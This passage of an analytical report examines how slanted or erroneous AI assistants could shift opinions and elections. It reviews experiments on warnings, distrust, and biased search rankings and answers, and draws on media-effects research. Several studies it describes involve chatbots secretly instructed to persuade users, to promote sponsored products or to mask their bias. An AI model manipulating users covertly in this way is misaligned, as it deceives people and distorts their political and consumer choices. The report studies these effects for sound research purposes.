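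An error would therefore change 300 votes whether it was shown to all 100,000 users or only to these 10,000 undecided ones. That is 0.3% of the larger group and 3% of the smaller, so targeting undecided people makes the error look ten times as effective without changing any more votes. The 300 votes would shift a candidate's share by 0.03 percentage points and the margin by 0.06.

The real number could be lower, since undecided American voters were only a little more than half as likely as committed ones to plan to ask a chatbot about candidates. Adjusting for that difference reduces the 300 votes to about 170. Even if undecided voters moved three times as far as assumed here, the total would be about 500 votes in a million.

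### The last days before a vote

An error just before polling day has less time to fade, and journalists have less time to correct it, but it reaches fewer people than an error repeated throughout the campaign. If half of an error's effect normally lasts until the vote, an error in the final week might keep all of it. But if only a fifth of users ask about the topic that week, the error has 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 of the effect it would have if every user saw it and none of it faded. The same error over the whole campaign would have 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. These shares are illustrative, and no experiment has compared AI errors made at different times before an election.

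### Different answers for different people

In the British experiments, personalisation made the models only about 5% more persuasive. If it increased the effect of an error by the same proportion, that effect would rise from 0.30 points to about 0.31. But those experiments personalised arguments, and nobody seems to have tested errors chosen to fit what a particular person doesn't know.

The personalisation in ordinary models also wouldn't move the public in one direction, because it follows each user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The models' answers became more liberal when a short biography described the user as liberal, and more conservative when it described the user as conservative. Replacing a term that one side prefers with the other side's term,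 such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", made the freely available models switch sides on the issue in 16.9% of cases and the commercial ones in 4.2%.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test how the answers affected users, but answers that err toward what each user already thinks would tend to push supporters and opponents of nuclear power apart. To shift the average opinion, the errors would have to favor the same side for both groups, so half of the users would get answers that go against their existing view.

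## Whether warnings and distrust protect users

A slightly slanted answer about nuclear power might shift a reader's opinion by 2 to 5 points if she thinks the assistant is neutral. She might resist it if she was warned beforehand or already distrusted AI. In some experiments, a short warning roughly halved a chatbot's effect on political opinions. In others, people who knew about the bias shifted just as far as those who didn't. The difference seems to depend on what the warning said and whether people had any way to argue back.

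### Warnings that name a motive or a side

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such labels make chatbots less persuasive. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that spoke for a campaign and was told to persuade them with facts. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw both this label and a notice saying that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion and hide this aim, with the instructions quoted below.

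The AI label gave people no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. The notice about the chatbot's aim made people argue more against its points in their heads. They wrote slightly more messages rather than cutting the conversation short, but they had to stay for at least two rounds, and in daily life some would leave.

A warning can also work without revealing anything about the particular chatbot. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48%. Telling some people which way the model would argue made no clear difference.

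That 48% is an average of percentages. In points, the warnings removed about 2.1 from a shift of roughly 8.4, or about a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain. Warnings may reduce real persuasion by more than these percentages suggest, because some of the measured shift may be drift that a warning can't prevent. Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer a question again, and this can look like persuasion because the model usually argued against people's initial position.

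In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT had instructions to truthfully correct 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to 30 points out of 100. The fall was 23% smaller among people who first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. It was 28% smaller when the warning also described political donations and statements by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from that party.

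A more general notice had no detectable effect. It told people that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and should be treated as helpful tools, not as the final word. In the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, people who read this notice ended up 0.017 SD closer to the misconception than people who read nothing, compared with 0.223 SD for the strongest partisan warning.

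### Warnings that did little

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points with no warning and by 9.1 points among people warned that the AI would try to change their minds. Only 132 people saw the warning, so it could have reduced the AI's effect by anywhere from nothing to about half. This result therefore conflicts less with the British one than it seems to.

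Warnings failed more clearly in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it also tried to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered this only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Halving the effect of the persuasion would have required a drop of 17 percentage points.

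Disclosing the sponsorship afterwards also had little effect. Salvi and colleagues let participants trade their book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, and most participants who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

Warnings also failed in the experiments with biased autocomplete, whether people read them before or after writing. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) reports that in Fisher and colleagues' chatbot experiment, about half of those who talked to a biased model recognised its bias but were influenced as much as those who didn't. This is weaker evidence than a warning experiment because the researchers asked about bias only at the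 end, and people who noticed it may have had more heavily slanted conversations.

| Experiment | What people learned, and when | What they were doing | Change in the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It is an AI (before and during) | Discussing a policy | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It has instructions to change your opinion (before and during) | Discussing a policy | About −50% |
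| Orchinik and Rand | People can prompt AI to persuade (before) | Discussing politics | −48%, or about −25% measured in points |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased (before) | Discussing an economic misconception | None |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It leans against your party (before) | Discussing an economic misconception | −23% to −28% |
| Costello and colleagues | It will try to change your mind (before) | Discussing a conspiracy theory | About −16%, possibly chance |
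| Salvi and colleagues | It will promote some products (before and during) | Choosing a book | About −17%, possibly chance |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | It is biased (before or after) | Writing an essay | None |
| Fisher and colleagues | Some noticed the bias themselves (asked afterwards) | Learning about a policy | None |

### What makes people argue back

One explanation is that people look for counterarguments when they know that someone wants to persuade them, while a general notice about bias gives them no reason to. This fits the British experiment, where only the notice about the chatbot's aim worked. It also fits the results of the two general warnings, since Orchinik and Rand's effective warning mentioned motives and manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's ineffective one presented bias as a flaw that designers try to fix. The comparison between these two warnings is rough,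 because the topics and models also differed.

But people seem to resist a chatbot that may lean against their side even when they don't suspect that the bias is intentional. DiGiuseppe and Robison's milder partisan warning told participants that, because of its training data, ChatGPT might "inadvertently" reflect the other side's views. It still reduced persuasion by 23%. After the stronger warning, participants wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT.

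Knowing that an assistant is trying to persuade them does not always protect users. Shoppers have no opposing case to make against a sponsored book, which may still be good. People writing with autocomplete have no one to argue with because they write the biased view themselves, as Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* explains. The conspiracy believers could argue with the AI, but it answered their evidence point by point, which may have left them little to say.

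A general warning worked in one case. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people sorted images of tissue samples into healthy and diseased with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those who had read that AI can be wrong or biased were less likely to adopt its bias. All participants could check every suggestion, because the diagnosis depended on which colour of cell was more common. Even so, the warned participants made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

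A warning therefore seems to work best when it gives people a reason to doubt the answer and they also have a way to challenge it, such as their own arguments or evidence in front of them. No experiment has varied both, so this reading of the results is plausible but untested. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured counterarguing after they measured opinions, so they can't show that it caused the resistance.

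People can think less of a persuader without resisting it more. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot adapted its style to participants' physical signals, and the researchers disclosed this halfway through. Participants then rated the chatbot less persuasive, but the direction in which their attitudes moved did not change. Since disclosure always came at the midpoint, tiredness or boredom could also explain the lower ratings.

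### When nobody declares the slant

A voter who asks what a reactor costs usually has no reason to doubt the answer and no quick way to check it. A company that secretly slants its assistant won't publish the instruction to do so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit, because otherwise they depend on what the company chooses to report. Many assistants already display a notice that they can make mistakes, but this is closer to the general notice that had no effect.

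Orchinik and Rand's warning is more promising because a school or an election authority could give it without knowing whether the assistant is slanted. If it reduced the effect of a slanted answer by a quarter to a half, the 2 to 5 points would become roughly 1 to 4. But the warning would probably do less than that, because in the political experiments where warnings worked, the chatbot argued for a position, so people could recognise what they had been warned about. An answer with three paragraphs on cost overruns and half a sentence on low emissions does not look like an argument, so people may not connect it with the warning.

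A slant can be harder to notice when it is subtle. In the book experiment, participants' accuracy in identifying promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5% when the chatbot was told to hide its aim. The chatbot also became less persuasive, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book.

Participants in the warning experiments also read the warning just before a single conversation. In ordinary use, a voter might hear a warning at school and ask an assistant about nuclear power years later, and people may stop paying attention to a notice they see every day. It seems fair to guess that a public campaign of general warnings would reduce the assistant's effect on beliefs by between zero and a quarter.

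### Distrust of AI in general

Many people are wary of AI even without being warned about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that more Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on them and on society than a positive one. In Verasight's poll, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

This caution probably protects people mainly by keeping them from asking. The survey figures for reach already exclude people who don't ask, so an estimate of the total shift should not subtract them again.

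Distrust gives less protection to people who do talk to an AI. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each one-step increase in trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 2.1 points more persuasion. But people with trust well below average still moved by 10.7 points. Resistance can also change separately from trust. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced persuasion without clearly reducing trust in AI.

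### Attacks on an assistant's neutrality

Politicians and news outlets already give partisan warnings about AI bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that Donald Trump and Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival assistant Grok, have often called AI "woke", while prominent Democrats have criticised it for racial and gender bias. In a Fox News report, *The AI you use every day is biased*, Macias (2026) told readers that hidden design choices shape what AI systems tell them.

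So far, such attacks have not turned Republicans against AI as a whole. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but that Republicans' views have since become much more favourable than Democrats'. However, in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

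Suppose a biased assistant lowers its users' support for nuclear power by 4 points, and a politician then convinces half of them that the assistant opposes their party. If those users resist as much as people did after the strongest warning, their support falls by 2.9 points instead of 4, and the average fall across all users is about 3.4 points. The politician's attack removes only a seventh of the overall effect, and it increases disagreement between the two halves of the public.

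This assumes that the other half react as before. They may instead trust the assistant more if they hear that it favours their side, a possibility DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test. An attack can also be wrong about the direction of the bias. If conservatives hear that an assistant is left-wing but its hidden slant on some issue is right-wing, they will be the most likely to resist it, even though they are not the ones who need protection.

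### Rival assistants and other sources

A voter who doubts an answer can ask another assistant, but it may have the same slant. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that every model tested except Grok leaned liberal in its default answers, though the lean varied by issue. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) studied six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election and found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took fairly similar positions. GPT was more neutral, and Grok differed on several questions about migration, crime and gender.

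Competing assistants therefore protect users better against a bias that one owner added to its assistant than against a bias that many models acquired in training. If four assistants all lean against nuclear power, a voter who asks a second one may only become more confident in the biased answer.

A rival assistant can be useful even if it doesn't share the user's politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots that leaned left or right. People came to trust false headlines less and true ones more, even when the chatbot leaned the other way. It was somewhat less effective at raising trust in true headlines from the other side of politics.

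Wrong and inconclusive checks also changed people's trust, so a slanted assistant could discredit an accurate newspaper report. People may also choose a fact-checker that suits their politics. He and colleagues cite early research in which Republicans on X, formerly Twitter, tended to pick Grok over Perplexity, a more neutral chatbot.

At least a fifth of American adults use both ChatGPT and Gemini, though they may not ask both about nuclear power. If a fifth of the slanted assistant's users also asked a fair rival, and this halved the slant's effect on them, the average effect across all its users would fall by a tenth.

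### The cost of distrust

Resistance to an AI's answers protects people from slanted ones but can also keep them from learning from good ones. Among people who strongly held an economic misconception, 34.4% gave it up after talking to ChatGPT with no warning, compared with 22.1% with the strongest warning. The warning also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their views again.

A warning that makes users discount all of an assistant's answers is a poor trade when nearly all of those answers are fair. Suppose a voter reads 20 accurate answers on disputed subjects for every slanted one, and a warning makes her discount them all by a quarter. She then loses a quarter of what the 20 accurate answers would have taught her, to avoid a quarter of the harm from the slanted one.

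A better warning would make people doubt only the unreliable answers. One approach is inoculation, which teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques before they encounter them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable information from unreliable, without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies with 7,286 people, learning to spot emotional manipulation did not help them judge what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed material such as social media posts rather than conversations.

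Strong evidence may survive a warning better than weak arguments do. Costello and colleagues' AI lost little of its effect when people knew its aim. In a separate test, it lost about two-thirds of its effect when it was told to argue without facts. But the strongest partisan warning weakened ChatGPT's corrections of economic misconceptions by 28%, even though those corrections were also meant to be truthful. Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested whether their warning also reduces the influence of accurate answers.

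## What experiments with biased search results show

Before AI assistants existed, researchers were already asking whether a popular information service could tilt an election. The American psychologist Robert Epstein has studied since 2013 how a search engine could change votes by putting pages that favour one candidate at the top of its results. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) describes five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, and concludes that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The effect in a real election is probably much smaller than this figure suggests, partly because the figure is easy to misread.

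### The mock search engine

The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area. To find people with no preference, the researchers used Australia's 2010 election, between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Participants read short biographies of both candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offered 30 real search results on five pages, and answered the questions again.

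All participants had access to the same 30 web pages, but the order differed between groups. In the first group, the pages most favourable to Gillard came first and those most favourable to Abbott came last. A second group had the reverse order, and a third had a ranking that favoured neither. Participants spent most of their time on the first page of results, so people in the first group read mostly pages that favoured Gillard. People search in much the same way in daily life. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on a real search engine, 91.5% were on the first page and 32.5% were on the first result.

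In the first experiment, a quarter of the people shown biased rankings noticed the bias. In the second, the researchers masked it by swapping the results in positions 4 and 27, so that one of the six results on the first page favoured the other candidate. In the third, they swapped positions 3 and 28, and nobody showed awareness of bias. Some people may have noticed without mentioning it, because the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them.

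In their fourth experiment, Epstein and Robertson reused the mask from the third with 2,100 Americans online. They ran the fifth during India's 2014 national election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted. Each participant saw search rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

### What the headline percentage means

The main result of each experiment is a number that Epstein and Robertson call vote manipulation power, or VMP. It is the percentage increase in the number of people who support the candidate their search results favoured:

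$$\text{VMP} = \frac{x' - x}{x}$$

Here x is the number of supporters before the search and x′ the number afterwards, both totalled across the biased groups. In the large American experiment, 1,400 people saw biased rankings. Before searching, 701 of them supported the candidate their ranking favoured, and afterwards 961 did. The VMP is 260/701, or 37.1%, but a net 260 of the 1,400 people, or 18.6%, changed sides.

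A later replication found a VMP of 39%, which would turn 50 supporters among 100 undecided voters into 69.5. If a tenth of the electorate is undecided and all of them see the biased results, the favoured side's share of the total vote would rise by 1.95 percentage points and the margin would change by 3.9 points.

Epstein and Robertson give a formula for the largest margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-person race:

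$$W = i \times u \times \text{VMP}$$

Here, i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. In the paper's example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of these are undecided and the VMP is 25%, so W = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2%. The formula assumes that undecided voters would otherwise split evenly and that everyone online sees the biased results. For an AI assistant, i should be the share of voters who ask it about the election or referendum. If 10% of voters do, 10% of these are undecided and the VMP is 39%, the assistant could overturn a margin of only 0.39 percentage points.

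In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that VMP adds the effects of opposite manipulations, although a real search engine would favour only one candidate. She is right that Epstein and Robertson misdescribe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. In a two-person race, that proportion is about half the VMP. Their formula still gives the right margin, because each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later study using the same measure, correctly describes it as the resulting vote margin in a group that starts out evenly split.

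Zweig also criticises them for leaving the neutral group out of the calculation. In the large American experiment, a net 44 of the 700 people with neutral rankings moved to Gillard. This drift makes the ranking that favoured her look stronger than it was (172 people moved to her) and the ranking that favoured Abbott look weaker (88 moved to him). It cancels out in the average of the two.

Epstein has also often said that biased rankings can shift up to 80% of voters in some demographic groups. That figure comes from moderate Republicans in the large American experiment. As Zweig explains, anyone who looks at enough small subgroups will find some with extreme results by chance.

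### Voters who knew the candidates

The Indian experiment is the best guide to real elections. Its participants rated their familiarity with the three candidates at about 8 out of 10, while the Americans rated theirs with Gillard and Abbott below 2. In India, the number of people who supported the candidate their ranking favoured rose from 728 to 805, a VMP of only 10.6%. That means a net 3.6% of the 2,150 participants switched to the favoured candidate. If a tenth of an electorate were undecided and reacted like this, the favoured candidate would gain 0.36 percentage points of the total vote.

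Participants also rated how likely they were to vote for each candidate on a scale from −5 to 5, where each step is worth 10 points out of 100. Rankings that favoured a candidate raised that candidate's rating by 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, depending on the candidate, compared with rankings that favoured a rival. That is close to the 2 to 5 points estimated earlier for one slightly slanted answer about nuclear power.

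Epstein and Robertson argue that biased rankings could have had a larger effect in India than they measured. They remove 56 people who moved away from the candidate their ranking favoured, because a search engine could avoid showing biased results to such people. This raises the VMP to 19.8%. But the researchers could identify these people only from their final answers, and some may have changed their minds for unrelated reasons. If a ranking had no effect and people changed their minds at random, half towards the favoured candidate and half away, removing the second half would make the ranking look effective.

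Familiarity probably explains some of the difference between the two countries. Among the Americans in the large experiment, the VMP was 38.7% for people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% for those who said they knew them well. The Indian voters were also in the middle of a campaign, surrounded by other sources of information, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of those conditions from the effect of familiarity.

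### Replications and alerts

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, most of them American, in the last days before Britain's 2015 election. The candidates were David Cameron and Ed Miliband. With no warning on the page, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the original 37.1%.

The other participants saw alerts. A banner naming the candidate whom the ranking favoured reduced the VMP by 43%, to 22.1%. The same banner with a label beside every result, showing which candidate it favoured, reduced the VMP by 65%, to 13.8%. Warnings had a smaller effect in most of the experiments with persuasive chatbots. The labels probably worked so well because they showed people where to find results that favoured the other candidate. People who saw them spent more time on lower-ranked results, especially around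 the sixteenth, where the ranking switched from one candidate to the other. A single AI answer comes with no list of results to explore, and nobody can write an alert like this without knowing the direction of the bias.

Even the detailed alerts did not remove the effect completely. Only a ranking that alternated between the candidates did that.

Among people who saw no alert, the 8% who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest, with a VMP of 67.9% compared with 36.8%. In the 2015 paper, Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they see a visible bias as proof that the favoured candidate is better. Another possible explanation is that people who read more of the one-sided pages were more likely both to notice the bias and to change their minds.

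In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) extended the method to topics other than elections. They collected their data in March 2016 from 1,137 Americans without strong beliefs about the topic. The number of people on the side the search results favoured rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, by 30.9% on fracking and by 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be.

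Fracking is the closest of these topics to nuclear power. Before the search, 136 of the 286 people with biased rankings agreed with the side their results favoured. Afterwards 178 did, so a net 15% switched to that side. Half of the people with biased rankings noticed the bias, which the researchers had not masked.

### The Answer Bot Effect

The closest precedent for a slanted AI assistant comes from experiments on single answers. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested answer boxes, the short texts that search engines were already placing above their links, and spoken answers from a simulated voice assistant. The three experiments had 1,736 participants, all Americans who knew very little about the Australian politicians involved.

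When the search results were already biased, an answer box with the same bias made little difference. The VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. People who saw the box clicked on about a fifth fewer results.

In the second experiment, the results below the box alternated between the candidates. The biased box, seen by only 119 people, produced a VMP of 38.6% on its own, about as much as a whole page of biased results in the earlier studies. But the box was not subtle. One version began by stating that Gillard was "the better candidate". People's ratings of how trustworthy and likeable the candidates were did not clearly change, so people may have followed the box's recommendation without changing what they thought of either candidate.

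The third experiment used a voice assistant called Dyslexa, modelled on Amazon's Alexa. Participants picked one, four or six questions from a list of ten about the 2019 Australian election. When asked who wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, for example, Dyslexa named the candidate it favoured and added that his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. The researchers swapped the names for the other group, so at least one version of each answer must have been misleading.

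One answer produced a VMP of 43.8%, four produced 59.5% and six produced 65.8%. Only 5% of people noticed any bias after one answer, compared with 41% after six. When the second of six answers favoured the other candidate, 7% noticed the bias and the VMP was 50.0%. An assistant that occasionally favours the other side could therefore hide its bias from most people and keep most of its influence.

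People who noticed bias in search rankings shifted further than those who didn't, but this was not consistently true for bias in answers. In the answer-box experiment, the VMP was 12.5% among people who noticed the bias and 44.4% among everyone else. The gap was similar with four unmasked spoken answers but nearly disappeared with six.

The table converts the studies' findings to points out of 100. Where a study reports only the gap between two groups shown search results with opposite biases, the table gives half that gap.

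| Experiment | Material | Increase in supporters (VMP) | Shift in preference, points out of 100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Epstein and Robertson, US online | Ranking, unfamiliar candidates | 37.1% | 15 |
| Epstein and Robertson, India | Ranking, familiar candidates | 10.6% | about 3 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Ranking, no alert | 39.0% | 14 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Ranking, alert banner | 22.1% | 9 |
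| Epstein and colleagues | Ranking, banner and labels | 13.8% | 4 |
| Epstein and Li | Ranking, fracking | 30.9% | 12 |
| *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* | Answer box, balanced results | 38.6% | 9 |
| *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* | One spoken answer | 43.8% | 11 |
| *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* | Four spoken answers, unmasked | 59.5% | 24 |
| *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* | Six spoken answers, unmasked | 65.8% | 25 |

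The fifth and sixth answers added almost no points to the effect of the first four. Multiplying the effect of one answer by the number of answers would therefore overstate their combined effect, at least within a single session.

### Order or content

All the experiments in the table come from Epstein and his co-authors. Epstein and Li list 15 works that they consider full or partial replications of the effect, but Epstein is an author of eight of them, and at least one of the others found no effect of ranking.

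*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier experiments could not show whether people gave more weight to higher results or simply read more pages from one side. To separate these explanations, the researchers showed people ten results on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist, with equal numbers for and against, and varied only the order. Most participants changed their attitudes somewhat after reading, but the order made no difference to the change. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view most of the pages they read supported.

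This result is consistent with Epstein's experiments. On Kadoodle, at least five of the six results on the first page favoured the same candidate, so the ranking largely determined what people read. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) supports this explanation. In its experiment, the bias of a ranking helped predict how far opinions moved only among people who clicked on at least one result. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been easier to influence for other reasons.

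Other independent studies found little or no effect. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), people made several searches on a debated topic, and the level of bias in the results did not affect how much their attitudes changed. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) found no evidence of systematic opinion change among 203 participants, who saw either balanced or biased results. Epstein's experiments mostly excluded people with strong opinions, so they provide little evidence about committed supporters or opponents of nuclear power.

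The independent evidence is stronger for single answers. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, showed 182 people without strong views a page of search results about school uniforms, intellectual property or whether obesity is a disease. The page had a featured snippet at the top, which is a highlighted extract from a web page that answers the search directly, and the other results were balanced. People's attitudes tended to move towards the snippet's position, and people adopted its reasons. For instance, someone who read that school uniforms save money might use cost as an argument for them.

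These snippets were ordinary paragraphs from real web pages, so an answer can have an effect without declaring one side "better". The later experiments with one-sided AI summaries found much the same. The content of an assistant's answer probably matters much more than the order of the links below it.

### From Kadoodle to an election

The American participants got almost all their information about Gillard and Abbott from Kadoodle. Real voters also watch television, talk to friends and hear from both campaigns. Participants in the 2017 study could not change the search query, while a real user might search for "nuclear power safety record" or "nuclear accidents" and get different pages. Those participants were also told to do at least some research, which many voters never do.

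Epstein and Robertson reply that search is more dangerous than other media because a candidate can answer a hostile advertisement with another advertisement but can't correct a search ranking. They are right about the ranking, but a rival campaign can still reach the same voters elsewhere, as the campaigns in India did.

The researchers also acknowledge that the effect may be temporary, because people gave their final opinions immediately after searching and laboratory effects on attitudes sometimes last only hours. They argue that a real search engine could show people biased results hundreds of times over several months, but none of their experiments tested this kind of repeated exposure. Four spoken answers shifted opinions more than one did, but participants heard all four in one sitting.

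Epstein makes much stronger claims in public. In *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, he said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it. The experiments show what a biased ranking could do, but not whether Google has used one. His evidence that real results are biased comes from monitoring projects, which by the time he testified had recorded search results and other content from the computers of more than 13,000 voters.

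Google has dismissed his work as that of a misguided amateur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019), and has called it "nothing more than a poorly constructed conspiracy theory", as quoted in Mind Matters (2025). When Donald Trump accused the company of rigging its results, Google replied that it never ranks them to manipulate political sentiment, according to Talking Points Memo. These replies concern what Google does and don't address whether a biased ranking would change people's views.

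Epstein's highest estimate is hard to reach even with his own figures. At a VMP of 39%, a net 19.5% of undecided voters switch, so moving 25.5 million votes would require about 131 million undecided voters to see the biased results. That is 82% of the roughly 159 million Americans who voted in 2020. *The Answer Bot Effect* argues that up to 60% of voters may be undecided six months before an election, but many of them will have made up their minds by polling day with the help of other sources. At the 3.6% found in India, fewer than 6 million votes would switch even if every voter were undecided.

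## What newspapers, television and social feeds have done to public opinion

Nobody seems to have measured what a biased assistant does to a whole electorate over months or years, but researchers have measured the effects of a television channel, a newspaper and a social media feed. Their estimates range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than ten points, and the largest are the least reliable.

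### The arrival of Fox News

Fox News launched in October 1996, with political coverage well to the right of the other main American television news programs. By November 2000, it was available in about a fifth of towns with cable. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* compared election results in 9,256 towns to see whether Republicans had gained more in towns that had the channel.

The comparison is useful only if Fox did not go first to towns that were already turning Republican. Whether a town got Fox depended a lot on its cable company. Most towns had only one, it had room for a limited number of channels, and Fox had to strike a deal with each company. AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered Fox in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%. After adjusting for geography and features of the local cable system, DellaVigna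 and Kaplan found that towns with and without Fox had similar populations and had voted alike in 1996 and earlier. They also found no link between later getting Fox and changes in a town's vote between 1988 and 1996, before the channel existed.

Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. Fox News was available to only about 35% of households, so the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. This effect was small, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

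Republicans also gained about 0.7 percentage points in Senate elections, although Fox hardly covered most of those candidates. The channel therefore seems to have changed people's general political outlook, not just their opinion of Bush. Some of the gain came from higher turnout, particularly among conservatives in Democratic-leaning districts.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox persuaded 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, or 11 to 28% if only regular viewers are counted. In surveys, about 17% of people said they had watched Fox in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded at least half an hour of it in a viewing diary. Someone who asks an assistant one or two questions about nuclear power is more like a casual viewer. If 10% of voters asked, and half of them already agreed with the slant, a persuasion rate of 3 to 8% would change 0.15 to 0.4% of all votes.

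DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox's influence was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000. If it had depended on viewers not realising that Fox leaned right, it should have shrunk as the channel's reputation spread. Many viewers apparently knew about the slant and still didn't allow for it enough.

The original figures have a flaw, because many towns in the comparison group could get Fox. When Martin and Yurukoglu used more accurate data on where the channel was available, the estimated gain fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 percentage points.

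### How the effect grew

Within a few years, nearly every cable system carried Fox, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used the fact that Fox's channel number differed from place to place. A typical difference in channel number led people to watch Fox for 2.5 more minutes a week. Among the people who watched more for this reason, the Republican vote was 0.3 percentage points higher. Using the same method, they found no clear effect for MSNBC, a rival channel that moved left around 2006, though the estimate was imprecise.

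In one model of cable news, people choose channels that suit their views, and the channels in turn change those views. According to this model, taking Fox News off cable would have lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because Fox gained viewers and its coverage became more conservative.

The figure for 2000 is close to what the comparison between towns showed, but no similar comparison confirms the later figures. Barack Obama won in 2008 by about 7 percentage points. If the 6.34% of voters had all switched to him, he would have won by about 20, the largest lead in any presidential election since 1972. The model also extrapolates from a small difference in viewing. At 0.3 percentage points for every 2.5 minutes, an hour of Fox a week would raise the Republican vote by about 7 percentage points,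 but the first few minutes may have more effect than the last few. Fox's influence probably grew between 2000 and 2008, but its size in 2008 is very uncertain.

Martin and Yurukoglu also estimate that Fox would have maximised its audience with a much more centrist slant. Competition for viewers therefore did not make the channel centrist, and an assistant's owner might also accept losing some users for the sake of a slant.

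### A newspaper that Liverpool stopped buying

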